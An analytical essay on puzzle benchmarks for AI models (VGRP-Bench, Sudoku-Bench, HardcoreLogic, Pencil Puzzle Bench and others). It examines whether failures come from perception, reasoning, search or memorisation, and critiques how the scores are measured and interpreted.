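One medium puzzle, Field-Explore, was an exception. It resembles Minesweeper in that the player has to find hidden mines, and each revealed number gives how many of the surrounding cells contain one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 93% of these puzzles as text and at most 10% as pictures. Ren and colleagues attribute the high text score to the puzzle's purely local rules. Nearly all of this model's failures on this puzzle are due to something about the picture.

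The other medium puzzles can't support that conclusion. A model that solves almost none of them from text can't score much lower from pictures, so the gap would be small even if the model read images very badly. GPT-4o's result on 4×4 Sudoku falls in between, since the model failed most of the puzzles even when given the digits as text.

Better perception would certainly have helped the models Ren and colleagues tested, but the models' scores on the text versions suggest that it alone would have left most of the medium puzzles and all of the hard ones unsolved. *TDDN* (2026) nevertheless lists VGRP-Bench among its evidence that weak perception is a central bottleneck. It proposes a new image encoder, the component that converts a picture into a form the language model can use, and argues for fixing perception "rather than relying on stronger language reasoning".

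Multiplying a model's transcription rate by its solve rate on text puzzles predicts its solve rate on pictures only if the boards it can read are no easier to solve than the rest. Under that assumption, a model that transcribes 50% of boards correctly and solves 30% of text puzzles would solve 50% × 30% = 15% of the pictures. Ren and colleagues found that extra givens help with both reading and solving, so the assumption may not hold.

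Suppose half the boards have many givens and half have few. The model reads 80% of the boards with many givens and 20% of those with few. From text, it solves 50% and 10% of them, respectively. Its averages are still 50% for reading and 30% for solving, but its expected solve rate from pictures is now (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2, or 21%. An evaluator who multiplied the averages and expected 15% might wrongly conclude that the picture had helped.

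A bigger problem is that a text version interprets the puzzle's layout for the model, as well as removing the need to read pixels. A typed Sudoku assigns every digit to a row and column and marks every blank, which rules out the one-cell shift. A typed Killer Sudoku has to keep totals and digits apart, so whoever wrote the format has already decided what each number means. For Thermometers, the text has to specify which cells belong to each thermometer and which end has the bulb. Most of this interpretation is part of understanding a picture, but it is a different skill from recognising digits.

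Text can also make shapes harder to recognize, such as the outline of a tank in Aquarium, because cells that touch in the drawing end up far apart in a string of rows. If text helps with positions but hurts with shapes, a small gap between the two versions could come from two large effects that mostly cancel out.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, used a tighter control on images of 9×9 Sudokus. Their models first transcribe the puzzle and then reason from the transcription. To test the reasoning separately, the team replaced the model's transcription with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The picture and the format stayed the same, and only the accuracy of the transcription changed. Because the correct transcription gives the position of every digit, this control measures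 the combined effect of all transcription errors, including shifts.

Wu and colleagues considered a simpler measure, checking whether the model's solution is correct for the board as the model read it. They rejected this measure because a model can score well by misreading a board in a way that makes the puzzle easier. In Sudoku, for example, a model that overlooks half the givens has many more legal grids to choose from.

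They tested two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, which at first could neither read nor solve the boards. After training on 2,000 worked examples, Qwen's reasoning accuracy rose by 43.6 points and its perception accuracy by 9.8. InternVL's rose by 44.8 and 0.2 points, respectively. So both models could solve a good share of the puzzles when given the contents of the boards, but working from pictures alone, Qwen solved 6.4% of the test puzzles and InternVL 0.8%.

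Wu and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the training. Transcriptions made up only 2.5% of the text in the Sudoku examples, so errors in them had little influence on what the models learned. When the team gave transcriptions more weight, Qwen's solve rate rose to 18.4% and InternVL's to 14.6%, but too much weight slowed the improvement in reasoning. This is stronger evidence of a perception bottleneck than a gap between picture and text results would be, because improving the reading raised the solve rate. The evidence comes from two models far smaller than the leading ones.

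Larger models also have trouble with some pictures, and how well they do depends heavily on how the cells are drawn. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) had Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking transcribe fifteen 15×15 grids of filled and empty cells. One version showed the cells as typed symbols, and the other showed filled squares without gridlines. Both versions were images, so both required vision.

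With typed symbols, Claude and ChatGPT got about 91% of cells right and Gemini 84%. With filled squares, all three fell to between 60% and 73%. These figures overstate how well the models read the grids, because most cells were empty. Between 10.7% and 41.8% of each grid's cells were filled, so a transcription that left every cell empty would have scored between 58% and 89%. Levental also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of filled cells that a model found with the share of its reported filled cells that were correct, and gives no credit for empty cells. It was about 84% for Claude and ChatGPT with symbols, and between 29% and 39% for all three models with squares.

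Typed symbols also mark the empty cells, which might make columns easier to count. But printing text labels inside the filled squares brought the F1 scores of Claude and Gemini back up to between 80% and 86%, while ChatGPT reached only 51%. Claude and Gemini, at least, seem to locate a cell much better when it contains text.

A single figure for the performance gap between picture and text can mislead, because the gap may depend on the puzzle. A picture of a Sudoku consists mostly of digits, which suits models that are good at reading text, while a picture of an Aquarium or Star Battle board consists largely of outlines and blank cells. A model could therefore have a small gap on Sudoku and a large one on region puzzles even if it handles the rules of both equally well.

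### Solver feedback on pictured Sudokus

The GPT-5.5 full-grid results in the previous section come from *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, a July 2026 study. It tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released that April, and two open models, Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters) and Molmo2 (4 billion). Half of the 200 puzzles were easier and half harder. The models proposed a full grid in some runs and placed one digit at a time in others, and in both modes they could try again after an error. With MaxSAT feedback, a model saw the conflicting digits listed in text and highlighted in red on the picture.

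| Puzzles solved out of 200 | GPT-5.5 | Molmo2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time, verdict only | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| One digit at a time, MaxSAT feedback | 44 | 11 | 6 |
| Full grid, verdict only | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| Full grid, MaxSAT feedback | 73 | 28 | 13 |

The solver treats the rules of Sudoku as hard clauses, which it must satisfy, and the model's digits as soft clauses, which it may reject. It keeps the largest set of digits that can all belong to one legal grid and reports the others as conflicts. If the hard clauses also include the printed givens, a puzzle with one solution has only one legal grid, so the conflicts are exactly the model's wrong digits. Even with this feedback, GPT-5.5 finished only 73 puzzles, 52 of the easier ones and 21 of the harder ones.

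GPT-5.5's final grids were often close to the solution. In the full-grid runs with MaxSAT feedback, it solved 36.5% of the puzzles, and on average 80.7% of the cells in its final boards were correct. Part of that 80.7% may come from copying the givens, if the average includes them.

The low scores for placing one digit at a time may partly reflect the time limit of 30 minutes per puzzle. A board with 30 givens has 51 empty cells, so a model had about 35 seconds per cell even if it made no mistakes. A run also ended if the model proposed the same wrong digit ten times.

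These numbers don't measure reading the picture and reasoning separately, because the study had no text version of the puzzles, didn't score transcription, and told the models to output only the answer. The improvement with MaxSAT feedback could come from better reading or better reasoning, since a red cell can prompt a model to look at the picture again or reconsider a deduction.

### Taking the picture away

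Besides replacing a picture with a text version of its information, evaluators can withhold the picture entirely to find out whether a model needs it. Sharma, Li and colleagues ran this control in *PUZZLING-BENCH* (November 2026). They collected 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles, and picked 100 that had an image in the question and an answer in words.

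Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54.5% of the puzzles with the images and 31.6% without them. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% with them and 28.1% without. On the puzzles that each model completed in both conditions, accuracy fell by 23.5 points for Claude and 34.8 points for GPT. Random variation between runs can't explain losses this large, because overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points when Sharma and colleagues ran the same models twice on 215 text puzzles with identical prompts.

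GPT-6.1's score with images slightly overstates its performance. The model ran out of time on seven of the 100 puzzles, and Sharma and colleagues left these out of the percentage. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 64.5% to 60%. Sharma and colleagues warn that models tend to run out of time on the puzzles that are hardest for them.

Both models therefore solved around 30% of these picture puzzles without seeing a picture. They may have remembered published answers, but GPT-6.1 did no worse without images on puzzles posted after its training data ended (31.6%) than on those from 2020 or earlier (25.5%). There were only 20 newer puzzles, so memory could still have had a modest effect. A more ordinary explanation is that the text of the question often contains enough information. Opus solved 63.6% of the geometry puzzles without the image and did no better with it. The text also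 keeps a placeholder for each image with its alt text, a short description the poster can supply, and some of these descriptions may have given the models useful clues.

Only ten of the 100 puzzles had the site's tag for grid deduction, so the overall losses mostly concern other kinds of puzzle. GPT-6.1 gained at least 34 points from the images on each of the eight most common tags, including grid deduction, but with only ten puzzles under that tag, each puzzle accounts for ten points.

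With the images withheld, a model should score close to zero on generated Sudokus. There are 288 legal 4×4 grids, so a model that knows the rules but can't see the givens has a 1 in 288 chance of guessing a puzzle's unique solution. A clearly higher score would mean that the answers had leaked through the prompt or the training data. The short questions in VGRP-Bench have a much higher baseline, because a model can guess "water" or "empty" for a cell in Aquarium, or "valid" or "invalid" for a move. Running these questions without the images would show how much of a model's score comes from guessing.

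## Sudoku-Bench and the test of new rules

Each puzzle type in VGRP-Bench has the same rules on every board, so those rules may have appeared many times in a model's training text. Most puzzles in Sudoku-Bench, which Sakana AI announced in March 2025 and described in a paper that May, have rules that the model has to learn from the prompt. Sakana AI wanted a test in which remembered techniques would help little.

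### How Sudoku variants work

A Sudoku variant usually keeps the rule about rows, columns and boxes and adds others. Some have cages with printed totals, as in Killer Sudoku. The digits along a thermometer must increase from the bulb to the tip. (The Thermometers puzzle in VGRP-Bench is a different game with a similar drawing.) The digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base. A dot between two cells can mean their digits are consecutive or that one is double the other.

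Rules like these can replace givens. The 4×4 Sudoku in the first section, which had four givens, had two solutions, one with the top row ending in 3, 4 and the other in 4, 3. Adding a thermometer with its bulb in r1c3 and its tip in r1c4 would leave only the first solution, without a fifth given. An ordinary 9×9 Sudoku needs at least 17 givens to have a single solution, but many variants start with an empty grid.

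Some variants leave part of a rule for the player to deduce. The cages may add up to a total that isn't printed, or a line may be either a palindrome or a run of consecutive digits in any order. Sakana AI's stranger examples include one where the player has to find a rat's route through a maze of teleporters and another where the correct solution breaks the constraints drawn on the board.

Puzzle designers keep inventing rules, and by May 2025 they had posted more than 27,000 variants on one website, Logic Masters Germany. Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sudoku-Bench* that this variety makes memorisation infeasible. Even familiar rules can interact in a way no earlier puzzle has used, so a model that knows how arrows work still has to work out how to start solving a particular puzzle.

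This argument applies better to techniques than to answers. The test puzzles have appeared on *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel whose hosts solve variants on camera and explain every deduction. If a model's training data included transcripts of those videos, it could have contained the solution to a test puzzle, however original the puzzle's rules are.

Sakana AI also released training data from more than 2,500 of the channel's videos. It includes over 2,000 hours of transcribed speech (about 10 million words) and roughly 2 million moves, which a machine-learning model extracted from the video frames. The data is meant to train models to imitate human solvers, because most text on the internet gives conclusions without the reasoning that led to them. Anyone who trains a model on this data should check it for test puzzles before reporting a Sudoku-Bench score.

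### A hundred puzzles written out as text

Sudoku-Bench has 15 puzzles at 4×4, 15 at 6×6 and 70 at 9×9. The channel's hosts chose 50 of the 9×9 puzzles. The other 20 are difficult but ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, so a fifth of the test involves no new rules. Difficulty ranges from one star to five, and an expert can spend hours on the hardest puzzles before placing the first digit.

In single-shot mode, the model gives the whole solution in one response. In multi-step mode, it places at least one digit per response and receives the updated board, until it finishes the puzzle or makes a mistake. It can't take a digit back, but it can try and reject digits in its reasoning before placing one. The model can't run code or call a solver in either mode.

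The prompts describe every line, arrow and dot by the coordinates of its cells and contain no pictures. Seely and colleagues chose this format to isolate the reasoning. Most of the models they tried, including OpenAI's o3, couldn't convert pictures of 9×9 variants into accurate coordinates, so a test with images would have measured mainly that weakness.

As published, Sudoku-Bench tests reasoning from text, not multimodal reasoning, even though designers draw these puzzles for people to look at. It resembles the text half of VGRP-Bench, and a model that can't read a picture of a grid could still score 100%.

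The text may also make the reasoning harder. Seely and colleagues note that many break-ins are geometric or depend on symmetry, and the model has to reconstruct the shapes from a list of coordinates. They released software that connects a model to SudokuPad, an app in which people solve variants, and lets it take screenshots, colour cells and note down candidate digits. This would allow a multimodal, agentic version of the test, and they expect solving the puzzles from images would be a significant advance.

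### Ascension and Sumthings

The break-in is the first deduction that lets a solver make progress on a hard puzzle. Seely and colleagues' main example comes from *Ascension*, a 9×9 puzzle that starts empty and is rated only two stars for difficulty. It uses arrows and one additional rule, that equal digits can't be a chess knight's move apart.

The break-in involves five circles. The digit in each of the first four must also appear in another box, where the rules exclude every cell except those on the next circle's arrow. The digits on an arrow add up to the digit in its circle, so each of them is smaller than that digit. Each circle therefore holds a larger digit than the one before.

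The first circle is the sum of the two digits on its arrow. The second circle also has two digits on its arrow, and one of them equals the first circle. The second circle is therefore the sum of three digits, which have to be different, so it is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three larger circles must follow, so it can't be more than 6. It must be 6, and the three larger circles must be 7, 8 and 9, so the solver has placed four digits on an empty board without guessing.

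An expert took about four and a half minutes on video to find this, and about 35 minutes to solve the whole puzzle. None of the models that Seely and colleagues tested made any progress. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the constraints correctly but soon switched to guessing and search, and its answer was wrong.

The same model solved *Sumthings*, a 6×6 puzzle with the digits 1 to 6. Region borders cut each blue line into segments, and all segments of a line must have the same sum. Two of the lines each have a four-cell segment and a two-cell segment. Four different digits add up to at least 10, and two different digits add up to at most 5 + 6 = 11, so each segment on these two lines must add up to 10 or 11.

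Gemini then used the fact that a two-cell segment of one line and a four-cell segment of the other must together contain all six digits. If both sums are 10, the pair is 4 and 6 and the four cells are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which repeats the 4. If both are 11, the pair is 5 and 6 and the four cells are 1, 2, 3 and 5, which repeats the 5. So one line's sum must be 10 and the other's 11. Gemini searched through the two remaining cases until it found the solution.

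The human solver's insight and the model's search are closer than Seely and colleagues' contrast suggests. Gemini's opening on *Sumthings* uses the same kind of argument as the last step of the *Ascension* break-in, in which the smallest possible sum meets an upper limit. In *Ascension*, Gemini missed the chain of circles, which none of the rules mentions. The rules of *Sumthings* state the equal sums, which makes the starting point much clearer.

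### Scores since May 2025

Seely and colleagues ran each model once on each puzzle. These are some of their single-shot results, given as the number of puzzles solved:

| Model | 4×4 (of 15) | 6×6 (of 15) | 9×9 (of 70) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 11 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
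| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most of these scores come from the 4×4 puzzles, which Seely and colleagues included partly so that small models could solve some of the benchmark. A score of 14% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so o3-mini's lead over Gemini may be due to chance.

Seely and colleagues write that feedback in multi-step mode slightly improved results on the smaller puzzles, but their figures are more mixed. At 4×4, four models did better in multi-step mode than in single-shot mode, and five did worse. No model solved a 6×6 puzzle in multi-step mode.

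Sudoku-Bench also concludes from the similar scores in the two modes that the main difficulty is finding the break-in. But at 9×9 nearly every score is zero in both modes, so the scores would be similar whatever the main difficulty was. Multi-step mode also counts the correct digits placed before the first mistake, which is a finer measure, and Gemini averaged 1.8 on the 9×9 puzzles. But that average includes the 20 ordinary Sudokus, where the first few digits may be easy to find. Gemini would average nearly the same if it placed about six correct digits on each of those and none on any variant.

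When models failed, they most often gave a wrong grid with confidence. In other cases they gave up, said that the rules contradicted each other, or said that information was missing. Seely and colleagues suspect that models reported missing information because some boards had few or no givens, which would make them unsolvable as ordinary Sudokus. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, sorted the failures into these types, but many responses included no reasoning for it to use.

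OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reportedly scored 33% overall, more than twice o3-mini's score. Since o3-mini had already solved two full 9×9 puzzles on the benchmark, the newsletter Generative AI Art can't be right that GPT-5 was the first AI to solve one, though the claim might be true of 9×9 variants.

GPT-5 still led on March 25, 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed it at 80.0% on the 4×4 puzzles (12 of 15) and 25.7% on the 9×9 puzzles (18 of 70). If the reported 33% comes from the same run, GPT-5 also solved three of the 6×6 puzzles.

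By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, and Google and Anthropic also had newer models. GPT-5 probably kept its place because nobody had added results for its successors. The 25.7% is therefore a 2025 model's score and a poor guide to what models of late 2026 can do.

It is also unclear how much of the 25.7% comes from puzzles with new rules. A model that solved 18 of the 20 ordinary Sudokus and none of the variants would also score 25.7%. Karasawa and Ichikawa, in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, provide some evidence against that explanation. They found that recent language models did badly on Nikoli's ordinary Sudokus, although a small specialised network did well. Reporting the two kinds of 9×9 puzzle separately would settle the question.

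### When the model can run code

Seely and colleagues divide the puzzles into three classes by how hard they are for a model that can write a program or call a solver. Ordinary Sudokus become trivial. Variants that use only standard elements, such as arrows and cages, also become easy, because each element translates into a line or two of code. The third class contains puzzles whose rules are hard to express as constraints, perhaps like the one with the rat. Turning the text of these puzzles into a formal problem is itself a serious test.

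*Ascension* belongs to the second class. Seely and colleagues acknowledge that tools can easily solve many of their puzzles, by a route quite different from the one the designer intended. This is hard to reconcile with Sakana AI's announcement two months earlier, which said that the most challenging modern Sudokus "defy search algorithms". That may be true of some puzzles, but not of *Ascension*, the benchmark's best-known example.

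*Logic-of-Thought* (2025) describes one way to combine a language model with a solver. The model translates the rules and the starting board into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the user states the constraints and a solver finds solutions that satisfy them. The method achieved near-perfect accuracy on a modest range of puzzles, and its remaining errors included mistakes in translating the board.

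Wizwand's *Constraint Satisfaction on SudokuBench* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists five models with and without this kind of solver as of April 2026:

| Model | Alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| o4-mini | 15.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0% | 21.7% |

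Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10.3% of the puzzles alone, close to the 11% that Seely and colleagues measured, so the conditions were probably similar. With a solver, it could solve about three quarters of them. It must therefore have understood the rules of most puzzles it couldn't solve alone, at least well enough to write them down formally. Learning new rules was easier for this model than working out their consequences.

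DeepSeek-V3 gained much less from a solver. The solver works the same way for every model, so the difference between 21.7% and 74.7% most likely comes from the translation. A score with tools mainly measures how well a model formalises rules, while a score without them also depends on how well it deduces and searches. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether Gemini's remaining failures came from translation errors or from puzzles in the third class.

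### Whether a correct grid shows insight

Seely and colleagues present Sudoku-Bench as a test of creative reasoning, but they score only the digits. A program that tries digits in order can reach the same grid as a person who sees why the circles in *Ascension* must increase. Even with code forbidden, a model can still search by trying digits and backtracking in its written reasoning, as Gemini did at the end of *Sumthings*.

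In Sakana AI's first experiments, from March 2025, some models did reasonably well at finishing partly completed grids. From the original starting position, even the most advanced models placed less than one correct digit on average, and only o3 solved any puzzles. In a partly completed grid the break-in has already been found, so these results fit the view that models lack the insight to find it but can manage the rest. But every additional digit also shrinks the search, so a model with no insight would improve in the same way.

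The order in which a model enters digits in multi-step mode is not much better evidence. A solver who had found the break-in to *Ascension* would probably start with the 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the circles. But a model could first solve the whole puzzle by trial and error in its hidden reasoning, then enter the digits in any order.

A better approach would be to work out how much search each puzzle requires. A model that has 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning and uses 20 on each digit it tries can try at most 1,600 digits. If a solver that doesn't use the break-in needs a few dozen guesses, as Norvig's did on a hard Sudoku, the model could have found the answer by searching. If the solver needs millions, the model must have found some way to narrow the search, though not necessarily the one the designer intended.

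Failures are also ambiguous, because a model that fails on *Ascension* may have missed the break-in, or found it and made a mistake 40 cells later. For one attempt, we can tell which happened from Gemini's reasoning summary, but not from the score. Whether a model finds an answer by insight or by search matters here because Sakana AI chose these puzzles to find out whether AI can solve them as people do, though it hardly matters for most practical purposes.

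### Familiar puzzles with altered rules

The claim about memorisation needs a different test, one that compares the same models on familiar and altered puzzles. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *HardcoreLogic* on ten games, including Sudoku, Hitori and Minesweeper. They took 1,389 puzzles in familiar form, mostly from existing test sets, and generated 5,250 altered ones. All the puzzles are in text, and the models had to solve them without tools.

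Some of the changes make the puzzles bigger or leave more cells empty. Others alter the rules or the form of the puzzle, for example by replacing digits with letters. Another group of puzzles has no solution, to test whether the model notices. Across 21 models, average accuracy fell from about 64% on the familiar puzzles to about 35% on the altered ones, according to Liang and colleagues' 2026 conference slides. Every model, including GPT-5, did worse on the altered puzzles.

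Liang and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on "memorized stereotypes". Their results for Sudoku suggest that much of the drop has a simpler cause. They used a regression to estimate how much accuracy each kind of change costs:

| Change to Sudoku | Examples | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger search space | more empty cells, 16×16 grid | 39 points |
| Changed form | irregular regions, letters for digits | 23 points |
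| Changed rules | both diagonals must contain every digit; neighbouring cells can't be consecutive | 14 points |

The largest loss comes from the change that involves no new rule. The sizes of the losses are uncertain, because a second analysis limited to puzzles with only one kind of change gave losses of 53, 52 and 38 points. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two analyses to the letter versions, which had little effect by themselves but are counted as a change of form and appear in combination with other changes.

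The familiar Sudokus were also unusually easy. Liang and colleagues calculate the search space of a 9×9 Sudoku as 9<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of empty cells. The median is 6.46 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 9<sup>26</sup>, for the familiar Sudokus and 3.04 × 10<sup>52</sup>, or 9<sup>55</sup>, for the altered ones. A typical familiar Sudoku therefore had only 26 of its 81 cells empty, while a typical altered one had 55. Even a model that relied only on reasoning, not memory, would do worse on the altered Sudokus because it would have about twice as many cells to fill.

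The limit on reasoning length made this worse, because Liang and colleagues stopped the open models after 32,768 tokens and counted any unfinished attempt as wrong. They had three language models classify 50 wrong answers from each of four models. For two of the stronger ones, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, 28% of the errors were attempts to search through too many possibilities. Invented facts were more common, at 38% and 34% respectively. The three classifiers agreed only moderately, so these shares are approximate.

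Even the drop in performance when the rules change is partly due to the number of empty cells. Liang and colleagues built these Sudokus to have several solutions under the ordinary rules but only one once the new rule applies, like the 4×4 grid with the added thermometer. This is sensible, because otherwise a model could ignore the new rule and still get the right answer. But it requires more empty cells, so the puzzles are harder as well as less familiar.

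With irregular regions, the model also has to trace each region's outline from @ signs typed between the cells. The rule itself barely changes, since every region must still contain each digit once, and the prompt specifies that the regions aren't squares. As with region puzzles in VGRP-Bench, a model may therefore fail because it misreads the regions, not because it keeps applying the methods of ordinary Sudoku.

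Minesweeper provides the best evidence that a new rule can by itself make a puzzle harder for models. In one altered version, each number counts the separate clusters of touching mines around a cell instead of the individual mines. If a cell has mines to its north, north-east and south, the usual clue is 3. The first two touch each other, so the new clue is 2. The models scored about 30 points lower on these puzzles than on the familiar ones, even though the search space is slightly smaller.

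That loss can't come from a larger search space. Unfamiliarity may not explain all of it either, because the player has to track which mines touch as well as count them. Replacing Minesweeper's digits with letters, which looks strange but adds almost no work, lowered the score by 0.1 points. The drop should have been much larger if the models were recalling boards from training, so they probably weren't, although they may still have relied on learned patterns that suit the usual rules.

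An evaluator could separate the effect of unfamiliar rules from that of difficulty by pairing each altered puzzle with a familiar one that takes a solver about the same number of guesses. Liang and colleagues already have some of the data for this. They ran Z3, a general-purpose solver from Microsoft, on many of their puzzles and recorded how often it had to choose a value or backtrack. Z3 also had to do both more often on the altered Sudokus.

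## Pencil Puzzle Bench and puzzles about regions

Pencil Puzzle Bench gets its variety from the number of games it includes, whereas HardcoreLogic alters the rules of ten games. Waugh, who released Pencil Puzzle Bench in March 2026, collected 62,231 puzzles of 94 types from 814 designers and picked 300 of them, covering 20 types, as a test. One of the 20 is Sudoku. In most of the others, the player shades cells, draws a loop or divides up the grid, and at least seven are region puzzles.

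The test has 15 puzzles of each variety: the five that need the fewest moves, five from the middle of the range, and the five that need the most. Because ten of every 15 puzzles are extreme cases, a model's average score is a poor estimate of how it would do on a typical puzzle from the collection.

### Norinori, LITS and Heyawake

In Norinori, the player shades exactly two cells in each outlined region, and every shaded cell must touch exactly one other shaded cell along an edge. The shaded cells therefore form dominoes, which may lie across a border. Here is a small example with four regions:

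```
A A B B
C C B D
C C B D
C C D D
```

Region A has only two cells, so the player shades both. They form a domino, so the neighboring cells r1c3, r2c1 and r2c2 must stay empty. Region B then needs two of r1c4, r2c3 and r3c3. Shading r2c3 and r3c3 fails because it would leave D only one available cell, r4c4. Shading r1c4 and r2c3 also fails, because r1c4 would need r2c4 as its partner, and r2c4 also touches r2c3. So the player shades r1c4 and r3c3 in B, and r2c4 as the partner of r1c4.

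D needs one more cell. It can't be r3c4, which touches r2c4, or r4c4, whose partner would be a third cell in D. That leaves r4c3, and the only cells of C that touch no finished domino are r3c1 and r4c1:

```
# # . #
. . . #
# . # .
# . # .
```

Two of the dominoes cross the border between B and D, so a player can't solve the regions one at a time. Still, every Norinori rule concerns either a cell's immediate neighbours or the contents of a single region.

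In LITS, the player shades one tetromino, a connected block of four cells, in each region. No 2×2 square may be fully shaded, which rules out the square tetromino and leaves the shapes that resemble the letters L, I, T and S. Two tetrominoes of the same shape can't share an edge, even if one is rotated or reflected, and the shaded cells across the whole board must form one connected area.

In Heyawake, the regions are called rooms. Shaded cells can't touch along an edge, and a number in a room gives how many of its cells are shaded. A straight run of unshaded cells may cross at most one room border. If five consecutive cells in a row belong to rooms A, A, B, C and C, at least one of the middle three must be shaded. A player who misplaces a border will apply this rule to the wrong cells. The unshaded cells must also form one connected area, a standard rule that Waugh's short summary of the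 game leaves out.

That last rule is difficult to check by looking at one part of the board. Take these three shaded cells:

```
. . # . .
. # . . .
# . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
```

The three shaded cells touch only at their corners, so they obey the rule about edges, but together they cut off the three cells in the top left. A program can detect this by starting at r1c1 and spreading to every unshaded cell it can reach. It reaches only three of the 22, so the board is in two pieces. The split happens when the player shades the last of the three cells, whichever one that is. On a 10×10 board, a chain of shaded cells touching at their corners can run from one side to the other.

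A break like this is permanent in Heyawake unless the player undoes a move, because shading more cells can't reconnect the unshaded ones. In LITS the shaded cells must connect, and a half-finished board is usually in several pieces that later blocks will join. Checking for connectedness therefore reveals a mistake in Heyawake but very little in LITS until the end.

### Checking the board after each move

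Waugh emphasises step-level verification, checking every intermediate board against the rules as well as the final one. The checking software comes from puzz.link, the website where the puzzles were posted. It checks the board, applies the model's move, checks again for new violations, then tests whether the puzzle is finished. When it finds a violation, it reports the broken rule and highlights the cells. A typical message in Nurikabe, another shading puzzle, is "Two numbered islands are connected".

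Suppose a model working on the Norinori example has correctly shaded r1c1, r1c2, r1c4, r2c4 and r3c3, and then shades r3c4. That cell now touches both r2c4 and r3c3, and r2c4 touches both r1c4 and r3c4. Only an undo can repair this. The checker can immediately report the violation and identify the cells involved, which is far more useful than just marking a finished grid wrong.

Suppose the model shades r3c2 instead. The puzzle can no longer be solved, because D can never get its second shaded cell. Two of D's empty cells touch finished dominoes, and r4c4 can't have a partner. The checker's report wouldn't reveal this. The new cell forms a domino with r3c3, and no cell has too many neighbours. The only broken rule is that C and D have just one shaded cell each, which is normal on an unfinished board. The checker would report a similar shortage in C after the correct move, r4c3.

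Step-level verification catches moves that immediately break a rule, but it can miss moves that make the puzzle impossible to finish. To catch those, a program would have to search ahead or look up the stored solution. Verification also accepts lucky guesses. Approximate Labs' release post, *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), therefore goes too far in claiming to evaluate "whether the reasoning process stays valid". The software checks boards, and the published solve rates depend only on whether the model finished the puzzle.

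The intermediate checks may prove most valuable for training. A developer can reward a model for each move that removes a violation, rather than only for a complete solution, which a weak model may never reach. But a reward based only on violations would count r3c2 as a reasonable move.

### Single-shot and agentic scores

In single-shot mode, the model receives the rules, a worked example and the board as text, and returns a list of mouse clicks that should solve the puzzle. In agentic mode, it can make one or more moves, see the new board, ask for a rule check, start again, or give up. It has no solver and no tool for running code.

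Waugh tested 51 models on all 300 puzzles in single-shot mode. Agentic runs are slow and expensive, so 45 models attempted only 30 puzzles that way, all from four varieties (Yajilin, Sashigane, LITS and Light Up). Three of the strongest models attempted 84 puzzles, with 36 (43%) from those four varieties and three from each of the other 16.

Because the sets differ, the fairest comparison between modes uses only the puzzles that a model attempted in both:

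| Model | Single-shot, all 300 | Single-shot, shared puzzles | Agentic, shared puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 81 (27.0%) | 17 of 84 (20.2%) | 47 of 84 (56.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 82 (27.3%) | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 28 of 84 (33.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking | 1 (0.3%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 9 of 30 (30.0%) |

GPT-5.2's gain of 30 puzzles is much too large to be luck, but Claude's gain of four with extended thinking could easily be luck, since Waugh ran each model only once per puzzle. Without extended thinking, Claude went from solving almost no puzzles to nearly a third, although with only 30 puzzles the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 48%.

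More reasoning also helped within single-shot mode. GPT-5.2 solved one of the 300 puzzles with reasoning turned off, 7 at low effort, 28 at medium, 62 at high and 81 at the highest setting. Waugh describes this as an 81-fold improvement, which is correct, but a second lucky solve with reasoning off would have halved that figure. The steady rise through the middle settings is better evidence that reasoning helps.

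Waugh concludes that reasoning depth and agentic iteration are distinct axes of capability. Both help in the benchmark results, but agentic mode changes several things besides giving the model a chance to correct its reasoning.

One difference is that the model sees the effects of its moves in agentic mode. In single-shot mode, it has to turn its solution into click coordinates without feedback, and the prompt includes a warning to study how the coordinates work. A model that solved the puzzle correctly but clicked one column too far to the right would fail. In agentic mode, it would see the misplaced cell and could fix it without any new insight into the puzzle.

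Agentic mode also gives a model much more room to reason. An attempt by Claude without extended thinking cost about $0.05 in single-shot mode and $10.89 in agentic mode, roughly 200 times as much. The true ratio is probably higher, because the records omit the cost of turns completed before a run ended in an error. Dozens of turns may substitute for extended thinking in a model that otherwise answers almost immediately. This would also explain why Claude gained little from agentic mode once extended thinking was on.

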